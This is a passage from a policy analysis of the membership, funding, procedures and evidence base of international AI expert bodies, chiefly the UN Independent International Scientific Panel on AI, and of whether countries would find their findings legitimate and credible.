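Whether people thought the process was fair depended more on the panel's make-up than on its finding, but whether they thought the decision was right depended more on the finding. This fits the distinction between legitimacy and credibility fairly well, although Chow and Han use different terms. A balanced panel might persuade M's citizens that it had treated their country fairly without persuading them that its measurements were correct.

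The experiment is weaker evidence about geographic balance. It varied race and gender but not nationality, and all the participants were American. Among all-male panels, a racially mixed one scored only three points higher on fairness than a white one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Participants also had little besides faces to judge the panel by, whereas a foreign ministry would see the members' qualifications and employers too.

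Surveys of people closer to power suggest that they care less about their own country's position than governments' speeches imply. *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers* (Tallberg and Verhaegen, 2020) uses interviews with 722 politicians, officials, editors, company managers and other influential people from Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States. They said how much confidence they had in eight international institutions and how much influence their country had in three of them.

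Perceived influence did not significantly predict confidence in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the UN climate convention or the UN Security Council, but perceived fairness and effectiveness did. For example, a one-step rise in satisfaction with the IMF's fairness roughly doubled the odds that a respondent had confidence in it. Comparisons between countries also fit poorly with the idea that influence brings confidence. In Brazil, which has no permanent seat on the Security Council, 59 per cent of respondents had confidence in it, compared with 55 per cent in the United States, which has a veto. In South Africa, 33 per cent had confidence in the Council and 39 per cent in the World Trade Organization, where the country has an equal vote.

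Influence and confidence may still be linked. All three estimates were positive, but too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a modest one. The respondents were not a random sample, and Tallberg and Verhaegen could not show whether perceived fairness produced confidence or the reverse. A state's influence also differs from an expert's nationality. Someone might care little about her own country's vote but still think it unfair for fourteen of a panel's twenty members to work in the United States or western Europe. If so, membership would affect confidence through perceived fairness, which the survey measured only as a whole.

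### The explanation from self-interest

A simpler explanation is that governments accept findings that suit them and criticise a body's membership when its findings do not. The disputes over methyl bromide and graduation are consistent with this. In both, what a government stood to gain or lose predicts its reaction better than who sat on the body does.

Many scholars of international relations would expect this. Clark and colleagues describe a sceptical view in which governments assume that others produce information to gain an advantage, and powerful countries use assessments to manipulate weaker ones. They add that governments may be more open to outside expertise when a problem is complex and their own welfare depends on what other states do. Advanced AI seems to meet both conditions, so there is some reason to hope that M would listen.

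In the American experiment, people responded to who sat on the panel as well as to what it concluded. This counts against the strongest version of the self-interest explanation, in which membership makes no difference once people know the finding. Among people who read the satisfied report, which was the less popular one, 52.5 per cent thought the process fair if the panel was mixed in race and gender, against 35.7 per cent if it was all white and all male. With the critical report, the shares were 52.2 and 42.4 per cent. The mixed panel raised trust by 11.6 points with the satisfied report and 11.7 with the critical one.

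But none of the participants stood to lose a trade preference or face an inspection, so they were free to judge a panel by how fair it looked. A government with more at stake may care more about the outcome than about fairness, and no study here measures how quickly concern for fairness weakens as the stakes rise.

Governments also have a self-interested reason to care about membership. If a seat can make approval 22.6 points more likely, a government that cares only about results should want one for its own national and worry about seats held by its rivals' nationals. M's complaint about the panel could therefore be self-interested and still correct. It is harder to tell whether M would resist an unwelcome finding less if it came from a panel with different members.

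### Evidence that could separate the two

The most direct test would be an experiment in which officials all read the same technical report. The experiment would vary the nationalities and workplaces of the panel's members, and whether the finding added to the duties of the official's own country. Officials facing an unwelcome finding would contest it less often when the panel was balanced if membership had an effect of its own, and equally often whoever was on the panel if only self-interest mattered.

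Information about the panel would have to be kept separate from information about the quality of its work. *Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) is a possible model, since it examined how both kinds of information affect what citizens in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States think of seven international organisations.

The main obstacle is recruiting enough participants. Chow and Han had about 320 people in each of their eight groups. The mixed panel raised fairness ratings by 16.8 points with the less popular report and by 9.8 points with the more popular one, but with groups that small the seven-point difference could easily be due to chance. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2020), in *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations*, surveyed almost 10,000 members of the public in three countries. Officials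 are much harder to recruit. The survey of elites took almost two years to reach 722 people, only about half of them politicians or officials. An experiment of that size could detect a large effect of membership but would probably miss a modest one.

Existing records could also help, because the methyl bromide committee judged dozens of nominations from the same countries while its membership changed. Researchers could compare how often a country contested cuts of similar size when it had a national on the committee and when it did not, much as Flues and colleagues compared periods before, during and after a country's time on the Executive Board. They would need to account for how much of the gas each country uses, because heavy users have more at stake and probably also have more specialists who could serve on the committee.

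Objections made before a body has reported can also help show whether governments care about membership itself. The delegates who criticised the CDP's first list of names in 1998 could not have been reacting to its findings, because it had none, but they might have been guessing what the members would find. An objection to membership from a government that had just benefited from a finding would be stronger evidence, because that government would be putting its own gain at risk.

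## How members were chosen for the AI expert bodies that exist

Two governments objected to the membership of the UN AI Panel in February 2026, before the panel first met. The United States called for a vote on the list of forty experts and voted against it, and Ukraine abstained because of one expert on the list.

The UN AI Panel is the only expert body on AI that all UN member states helped create. The European Union has its own scientific panel, which advises on how to classify AI models. Governments that met at a summit in Britain in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report.

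### Six months of drafts

In September 2024 the UN's member states agreed to create a scientific panel on AI, but they did not decide who would sit on it. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on that question in New York. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, wanted a panel like the IPCC. In February 2025 it proposed a plenary of government representatives and a bureau elected by states, with independent scientists doing the assessments (Group of 77, 2025). It also wanted the panel to commission new studies where too little was known, particularly about developing countries.

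The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gathered the ideas states had put forward by the end of that month, including a committee to select the experts. In March the Group of 77 (2025) "strongly" rejected the committee as unnecessary, because states would elect the bureau themselves. The bloc argued that balancing political legitimacy with scientific credibility required several tiers, with separate roles for governments and scientists.

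Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc, says developing countries made a more modest request, for a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and that the global North opposed even this. But a plenary of governments with an elected bureau is much more than a tenuous link. Oweke may be describing the position the bloc had retreated to by the end of the talks, though a former negotiator also has some reason to make the request sound mild.

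The first full draft of the resolution on a Scientific Panel on AI came out on 19 March 2025. It proposed two committees, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks. The Secretary-General would appoint twenty experts to run the work, and the General Assembly would elect forty advisers to contribute to it. These numbers are close to those in the Oxford Martin proposal for separate political and technical bodies.

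The May draft went further towards the developing countries' position. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a "Plenary on AI" that would meet twice a year, discuss the panel's work and give it input. An appointment committee of twenty would choose the panel's forty members. States would nominate and elect half of that committee through the plenary, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half.

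CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records that both the plenary and the committee had been dropped by 4 June. The Secretary-General would now recommend a closed list of forty people, and the Assembly would appoint them. This was a clear defeat for the developing countries' plan, but some on the other side were also dissatisfied. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, wanted non-governmental groups to have a broader role in choosing members and warned against "a purely state-led selection process".

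After that, negotiators argued about the conditions that the list would have to meet. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) contained few conditions, the third added several, and the fourth changed them again. The UN General Assembly adopted the final version, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025.

| Version | Most members allowed | Governments' nominations | Conflicts of interest |
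|---|---|---|---|
| Second revision, June | No limit | "Due consideration", along with other nominations | Disclosure encouraged |
| Third revision, June | Two of one nationality | "Due consideration", along with other nominations | Disclosure required |
| Fourth revision, July | Two of one affiliation | Not mentioned | Disclosure required |
| Final resolution, August | Two of one nationality or affiliation | "Due consideration" | Disclosure required |

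The nationality limit matters most to countries with few AI specialists. Under the July wording, any number of Americans could have joined the panel as long as no more than two came from the same institution. The final wording allows the United States and China at most four seats between them, a tenth of the panel, however many of the world's best-qualified people they have. Neither TEAP nor the IPCC has such a cap.

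"Due consideration" is only a general aim and much weaker, though it gives governments a reason to send in names.

The other criteria are outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. The Secretary-General must also consider candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and UN employees are ineligible. The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. It may cover only non-military AI and may not prescribe policy in its yearly report.

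After the members are appointed, the panel's co-chairs report to the Assembly up to twice a year and hear states' views. The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference at a review in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. A government that dislikes how the panel works can therefore try to change its mandate well before the first forty members' terms end.

### From 2,600 applicants to forty names

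Applications were open from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* described the post as unpaid, yet more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. About one in 65 applicants was chosen, compared with roughly one in six of those nominated to the IPCC.

According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*, three UN offices reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. Guterres then sent a single list to the Assembly.

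The FAQ repeats the criteria but does not explain how the reviewers weighed them. Unlike the reports of the IPCC's working groups, it does not break down the applicants by region, so an outsider can't tell whether the applicants were already regionally balanced or the reviewers had to work hard for balance.

The General Assembly appointed all forty members on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* summarises what the delegates said.

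The US representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and said that it and the UN's new yearly dialogue on AI governance were a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, she also complained about "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen. She added that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

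The complaint about transparency has some basis, since the UN's account does not explain how 2,600 names were narrowed to forty. But more openness would probably not have won American support, because a government that thinks the UN should not assess AI will object whoever sits on the panel. Two of the forty are Americans, the most the rules allow, and at least five other members work in the United States. As with methyl bromide, having many American or US-based experts on the body did not make the US government more willing to accept it.

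Ukraine objected only to the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative expressed "serious reservations" about the nominee, saying that he had close links with Russian institutions and was "managing a leading State-owned bank". The panel's only Russian is Andrei Neznamov. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as Managing Director of Human-Centric AI at Sberbank, a senior post but not quite the one Ukraine described. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine otherwise supported the panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it. But the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose one name without also opposing or abstaining on the other 39.

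The Group of 77 and China took the opposite position from the United States. Uruguay, speaking for the bloc, regretted that anyone had called a vote. The Group of 77 (2026) welcomed the Secretary-General's list and recalled that it had always wanted a transparent, inclusive and merit-based selection with regional and academic diversity. China separately urged the panel to make help for countries with less AI capacity a "core issue". The bloc had lost the argument over structure but accepted the people the Secretary-General chose, which was easier than accepting a determination would be.

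Seventy-two of the UN's 193 members did not vote. *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an essay in the magazine Envoy by a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes that small island states and smaller African countries were especially likely to be absent, and interprets this as quiet dissatisfaction. A simpler explanation is that small missions can't send someone to every meeting and may have expected the Assembly to approve the list without a recorded vote, as it did that day for two other appointments. The voting record doesn't show which explanation is right.

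### Where the forty come from and where they work

The Envoy essay also states that more than two thirds of the members come from the global North or hold dual nationality with a country there, a claim that anyone can partly check.

The UN's list gives each member's nationality and a short profile. The forty members have 37 nationalities, since the United States, China and Germany have two members each. The table below sorts members into the regional groups used in UN elections, once by nationality and once by the country of the main post in their profile. Five profiles do not make that country clear. The last column divides forty seats in proportion to the number of states in each group.

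| Regional group | By nationality | By workplace | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Eastern European | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Western European and other | 15 | 21 | 6 |
| Not clear | 0 | 5 | – |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The Western group has 15 members by nationality, two and a half times its proportional share, and at least 21 by workplace. Every other group has fewer members than its share by both measures. The cap of two members per nationality did not prevent this, because the Western group contains many countries with strong AI research and each can supply one or two people.

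Envoy's claim could be true, but the public record does not support it. Under the definition of the North that Tandon used for the IPCC (Europe, North America, Japan, Australia and New Zealand), 17 of the forty members, or 43 per cent, are northern by nationality. Adding Israel, Singapore and South Korea makes it 20. "More than two thirds" would take at least 27, so at least ten of the other members would need a second, northern nationality under Tandon's definition, or at least seven under the wider one. The UN's list does not record second nationalities, and the essay names nobody who has one.

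There is better support for the essay's claim that most members are affiliated with northern institutions or multinational technology companies. By Tandon's definition, 22 members have their main post in the North. Three more work for Meta, Microsoft and PATH, a health organisation based in Seattle, bringing the total to 25 of the 40.

The gap between where members come from and where they work is largest for Africa. Of the eight African members, four hold posts at universities in Canada, Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States. A fifth, an Ethiopian, runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and a sixth heads a company whose location her profile does not give. Only two, Vukosi Marivate in Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Kampala, work at African universities. Envoy argues that this kind of inclusion depends on individuals moving abroad and does little for institutions at home. That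 may be too pessimistic, since the member who teaches in Luxembourg also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But an African government that wants the panel to know what its own hospitals or ministries can do with AI has fewer than eight members to turn to.

The IPCC has a similar but smaller gap between citizenship and workplace. Half of its authors are citizens of countries in the South, and 42 per cent work there. On the UN AI Panel, 58 per cent of members are southern by nationality, but no more than about 40 per cent work in the South, if the staff of Meta and PATH are counted at their employers' headquarters. The panel therefore has a larger southern share than the IPCC by nationality and about the same share by workplace.

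Country M would still find the UN's panel more geographically balanced than its own hypothetical one. At least 16 of the UN panel's 40 members, or 40 per cent, work in the United States or western Europe, compared with 70 per cent of the members of M's panel.

### Members employed by technology companies

Most of the panel's members work at universities. Twenty-six hold university chairs or lectureships, either as their main post or alongside one at a research institute. Seven work mainly for companies, three for national research bodies, one for PATH and one for Rappler, a Philippine news organisation. Two members' profiles give no employer.

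The four members whom Oweke counts at large US technology firms work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. They are listed as French, German, Ethiopian and Italian, so a table of nationalities doesn't show their link to the United States. The limit on affiliation prevents any company from having more than two people on the panel, but nothing limits the number of members from the industry as a whole, or from one country's industry.

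Some academics also have commercial ties. According to their profiles, they founded or co-founded companies in South Africa, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. One of the Chinese members founded Alibaba's cloud computing business before moving to a state-backed laboratory. Such ties are common in AI research and do not show that anyone's judgement is affected.

Oweke reports that governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but not that it should be independent of governments. Oweke doubts that having four members with posts at these companies is compatible with that aim, and notes that some of the companies are accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. An employee who had seen that happen might be careful about what she wrote for the UN, even if nobody at the company ever mentioned it.

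The case for including them is much the same as for including chemical companies' staff on TEAP, and they hold four of the forty seats, so they can't outvote the other members. Including them would be harder to defend on a body that made determinations, because a Meta employee would then help decide whether Meta's own model had passed a threshold.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol handle conflicts of interest on TEAP through public declarations and recusal. The General Assembly's resolution requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members to keep doing so. But it does not require the UN to publish the declarations, and it has no procedure for keeping a member out of a discussion. Ukraine had doubts about Neznamov but could dispute only his appointment. If the UN examined his position at Sberbank and found it acceptable, a published declaration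 and a short explanation would have let Ukraine dispute the UN's reasoning.

### A panel without rules of procedure

The IPCC's member governments adopt its rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The UN AI Panel has no assembly of governments to do this, and Oweke explains that states could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have had to work out the rules and then apply them. After the vote in February, the United Kingdom's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they agreed.

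At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The panel had about three months to prepare a report for the UN's dialogue on AI governance in July. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents "a broad consensus", and no member "is expected to endorse every single point".

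That wording is reasonable for forty people working at such speed, but it doesn't define a broad consensus, and readers can't tell which findings were disputed or by how many members. TEAP's reports, by contrast, have to reflect minority views. Leaving such views out hurts even governments that want to rely on a finding, because they can't show that the experts who might have been expected to object agreed to it.

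In July 2026 Jason Tucker and four colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden included this point in a wider critique in Tech Policy Press. They argued that the report does not establish that the panel is independent of industry or of states. They pointed out that the panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and that forty experts from different disciplines and regions can be expected to disagree. They also criticised the report for relying too much on evidence from AI developers.

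They wrote that it was unclear whether states would filter the panel's findings, as governments do with the IPCC's summaries. According to the UN's FAQ, the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The resolution lets the Assembly hear from the co-chairs but gives it no power to approve their text. Members have also promised, as UN experts on mission, not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The board of the Clean Development Mechanism showed how little a formal rule can do alone, but these formal protections do answer the question of whether states would filter the findings.

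Tucker's group also objected that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covers inequality and the harms of existing systems much more thinly. They noted that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. The list of contents suggests otherwise, since four of the report's eight main findings concern how few actors build AI, how unevenly its benefits are spread, how little influence most countries have over it, and what they need before it becomes useful. Headings are a poor measure of emphasis, though, and the group's underlying complaint holds up well, because the panel has not explained how it chose its topics and nobody can tell whether the ranking reflects the evidence or the members' interests.

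Their strongest point is that the report contains no declarations of interest by individual members. Among comparable bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and his colleagues want the panel to publish declarations, as the agency does, and to have a conflict-of-interest committee and rules on recusal. They stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the group is unlikely to want it to fail.

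### Who pays for the panel and who staffs it

The resolution asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to add voluntary contributions, which must be made public. The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay's founder. The report says the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them.

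The names are public, but the amounts are not. The report does not separate money from help in kind or mention any conditions. The Group of 77 had asked in 2025 for the funding arrangements to be fully transparent to all member states, and a list of four names is a thin version of that. Tucker's group found it awkward that a panel which warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries depends on three high-income governments and a fortune made in technology. (Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, has received a grant from the same fund.)

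Spain has played an unusually large part in the panel. It led the negotiations jointly with Costa Rica, offered to host the first in-person meeting, gave money and has a national among the members. This can be read charitably as commitment, and Spain is neither a frontier state nor the home of a dominant AI company. The rules would have allowed China or the United States to do the same, but many governments would have complained. The treaty fund that pays for TEAP members' travel partly avoids this problem because it pools contributions from many countries.

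Oweke reports that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone to provide the staff, partly because UN bodies compete with each other for mandates and money. They referred instead to the whole UN system and an inter-agency working group. But that office now coordinates the secretariat, and its staff also handle fundraising and communications. It was also one of the three offices that reviewed the candidates.

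The secretariat draws on other parts of the UN. Nine rapporteurs came from the ITU, UNESCO, the UN's human rights office and two other bodies. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. According to a note in the report, they answer to the panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters. This is sensible, since staff who draft for forty busy volunteers can influence a text without meaning to. Tucker and his colleagues also want a clear barrier between the panel's scientific work and the rest of the secretariat, because the coordinating office has its own policies to promote.

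### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's panel has a smaller reach but comes closer to making determinations, because it advises on how particular models should be classified. Under the EU's AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models can be classed as posing "systemic risk", and their providers then have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing those risks. When the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, invited experts to apply, it listed advice on this classification among the panel's tasks. The panel can also alert the Commission to a risky model by a simple majority vote. The Commission decides what to do with the panel's recommendations.

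The European Union (2025) regulation that governs the panel allows up to 60 experts. At least 80 per cent must come from EU member states or from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which take part in the EU's single market. Each of these 30 countries gets between one and three places. A full panel therefore has at least 48 members from these countries and at most 12 from elsewhere. Thirty-one votes are enough to issue an alert, so the members from these countries could issue one even if all the others disagreed.

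The EU is also stricter than the UN about ties to industry. The European Union (2025) states in the recitals to its regulation that the experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. That would exclude the four UN panel members from US technology firms, and presumably Neznamov too, since Sberbank develops AI models. The EU avoids most disputes over recusal this way but loses some inside knowledge. The loss matters less for the EU than it would for the UN, because the Commission can legally require companies to provide information.

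Unlike the UN AI Panel, the EU's panel must have written rules of procedure. The European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires the members to adopt these rules by simple majority and review them at least every two years. The rules must cover voting, including by "silence", in which a proposal passes unless someone objects in time. But the panel's secretariat must propose the rules and agree to them, so the experts can't adopt a procedure that it opposes.

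Outside Europe, the panel has no legal authority over any government. It advises on models, and the duties fall on companies that offer their models in the EU. Those companies may well be from the United States, China or M. If M's leading company wanted to sell there, it would be subject to a classification shaped by a panel on which M had no right to a seat. M's government could accept that in exchange for access to a foreign market, much as food exporters accept foreign safety standards.

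M's regulators might find the panel's work useful and copy its classifications, especially if they lacked the staff to test models themselves. The ban on ties to providers would make the panel more credible to them. Its legitimacy would be harder to extend beyond Europe. A panel that is at least 80 per cent European is a fair choice for applying European law, because European governments and voters can change that law. But if a global treaty relied on the same panel to place M in a stricter tier, M would have a stronger complaint than it had against its imagined panel.

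### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) separates governments from authors more sharply than any draft of the UN resolution did. According to the report, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The more than 100 independent experts who contributed to the report, led by Bengio as chair, had full discretion over its content.

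The countries with advisers include Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Mexico, as well as most of the large Western economies. Their governments could see the report's contents in advance and point out errors, but they had no say over the wording and did not have to endorse it. That let the authors publish in February 2026 without the line-by-line negotiation that slows the IPCC. It also means a government that dislikes the report can disown it without consequence, even if its own nominee commented on the draft.

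About 160 UN member states had no adviser of their own. The UN's nominee could speak up for them in general terms, but one person can't know the concerns of 160 governments. This may be tolerable for an assessment, and a panel with an adviser from every country would be hard to manage.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN AI Panel. He is the world's most cited computer scientist, according to his UN profile, and few people would have more credibility in either role. But a government that doubted the panel's view of AI risk and turned to the International AI Safety Report for a second opinion would be consulting a report that Bengio also leads.

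## Whose data and whose analysts a determination about AI would rest on

The UN AI Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* summarise other people's research and do not count chips or test models themselves. The panel that judged M would probably work the same way, so it could have four members from every region and still rely on measurements from a few organisations in one or two countries.

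To place M in a stricter tier, the panel would need to know how much computing capacity M has, how large its training runs have been, and how well the resulting models perform. The companies involved have the best records of all three. Outsiders see what those companies choose to publish, and a few research groups and government institutes try to fill the gaps.

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group in the United States, estimates computing capacity and the size of training runs. METR, another American non-profit, measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Britain has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US Commerce Department tests them through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their Chinese counterparts include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information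 and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

| Evidence | Who holds the records | Who publishes results or estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Chip makers, cloud companies, customs offices | Epoch AI |
| Size of training runs | Developers | Some developers; Epoch AI |
| Model test results | Developers | Developers; METR; British, American and Chinese institutes |

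Most governments would find these records abroad and privately held. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to Stanford University figures in the United Nations panel's preliminary report. Companies produced 91 per cent of these models.

### Counting chips

According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent. That estimate was based on known clusters. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to trace chips instead, and estimates that 72 per cent of the computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself.

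These estimates look more widely confirmed than they are. The UN AI Panel uses Epoch's 75 and 15 per cent figures. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, charts computing capacity with Epoch's data. Many people get their country counts of large AI models from Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, which also uses Epoch's data. A diplomat from M who checked the UN panel's figures against the central bank's chart would be comparing two sources that both rely on Epoch.

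Epoch is not to blame for this, since few others do the work, and it makes its estimates fairly easy to check. It gives sources for each entry in its table of clusters and grades how certain the entry is. It labels one planned Meta campus a "rumor" and "unlikely", and notes that several figures are very rough guesses from the site's power supply. It also logs its mistakes, including an error corrected in April 2026 that had inflated its world total by about 5 per cent (Epoch AI, 2026).

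The estimates are weakest for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists their sources as earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and the media. Such sources are plentiful for publicly traded American companies, five of which own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Less is known about Chinese buyers, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put all of them in a single category and at first left out smuggled chips. The Federal Reserve's staff treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little about the country's computing infrastructure is public.

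Uncertainty about smuggling alone makes a large difference to estimates of China's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total and, according to Epoch, roughly 3 per cent of the world's. That implies China has about 1.3 million H100-equivalents that were not smuggled. Adding the low and high estimates for smuggling gives a total of 1.6 million to 2.9 million, or about 7 to 13 per cent of the world's stock. If a treaty's strictest tier began at 2 million, whether China fell into it would depend on which smuggling estimate was used.

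M could face the same problem and be less able to argue back. If it published little about its data centres, the panel would have to use a foreign estimate with a wide range, and M could hardly dispute that estimate without opening its own records.

### Two measurements of one Chinese model

Test results can diverge even when both sides report them honestly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V4 Pro model in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. If a treaty's top tier covered every state whose best model was within six months of the frontier, DeepSeek's tests would place China in that tier, while CAISI's would place it outside if V4 Pro was China's best model.

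The table gives the percentage of tasks in CAISI's tests solved by V4 and by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the American models V4 supposedly matched.

| Test | Questions | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 92 | 97 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber security) | Drawn from a university's training platform | 46 | 32 |
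| PortBench (software) | Secret | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly secret | 63 | 46 |

The two models score similarly on the public questions, where CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, but they differ more on the secret ones. V4's training data may have included the public questions or very similar ones. V4 may also be worse at the skills that the secret tests measure.

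To combine the scores, CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The method assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight. Among the nine tests whose results it lists, cyber security and abstract reasoning have only one each, and V4 did badly on both. Equal weighting may therefore have widened the gap, though CAISI says it finalized its set of tests before it saw the results.

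Secret questions make a score more credible because developers can't train models on them, but they also prevent anyone in China or M from repeating the test. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and has promised only a fuller description of it. A foreign government therefore has to trust that the questions were fair, and American politicians have made that harder. When CAISI released an earlier test of DeepSeek's models, the Commerce Secretary presented it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to. The scores may have been sound, but an official in Beijing would reasonably doubt that a finding presented that way came from a neutral examiner.

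### What the UN AI Panel cites

The UN panel's report can be only as independent as the research it uses. António Guterres described it as independent science "drawn from every region", according to the UN's *Preliminary Report* web page. His technology envoy went further in a UN press release, calling the realities it describes "independently verified".

The report has 386 references. The table below sorts two sets of them by the country of the first author's institution or, for reports and web pages, of the organisation responsible. The first set is every tenth reference, from number 10 to number 380. The second is the 22 references behind the main figures on AI's capabilities and on the concentration of AI development (numbers 10–21, 38–40, 107–109 and 168–171). Four references are in both sets. A different rule for sorting co-authored work would move a few entries.

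| Origin | Every tenth reference | Capability and concentration |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 | 17 |
| Canada, Britain and the rest of Europe | 7 | 2 |
| International bodies and mixed teams | 8 | 3 |
| Elsewhere | 3 | 0 |
| Unclear | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 22 |

American sources make up 45 per cent of the first set and 77 per cent of the second. The part of the report that most resembles a determination therefore depends more on the United States than the report as a whole does. The two entries outside the United States in the second row are from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner. No tests by a Chinese institute appear among the 22, even though China has the second-largest AI industry.

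The 22 references also come from only nine organisations. Epoch AI and METR account for eight, AI developers for another eight, Stanford University for two, and Scale AI, which sells training data to developers, for one. The other three are an OECD report and the *International AI Safety Report*, which the panel lists twice. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models itself, provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so even that report has close ties to one of the producers.

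The panel warns that developers design most of the methods for testing their own models' safety, and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the panel bases its own claims about capability largely on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this.

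The references partly support the criticism. Six of the eight documents by AI developers are cited where the panel discusses companies' own safety thresholds, and a company is the natural source for its own rules. The other two are harder to defend. One is a benchmark by OpenAI. The other, a blog post by Google's chief executive about a company event, is the panel's only source for the statement that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code.

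"Close to developers" also covers a wide range. METR and Epoch don't build frontier models, and it would be unfair to treat them as spokesmen for those who do. But they need developers' cooperation for some of their work, and sometimes there are payments between them. The panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from Epoch, rose from 19 to 88 per cent in little over a year. It doesn't mention that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark and has had access to most of its problems. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but a reader in M would want to know it.

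The panel had only three months, and little independent evidence about frontier models exists outside this small circle. But the panel could still have marked which figures came from a developer, which from a group with access to a developer's models, and which from a test that anyone can repeat.

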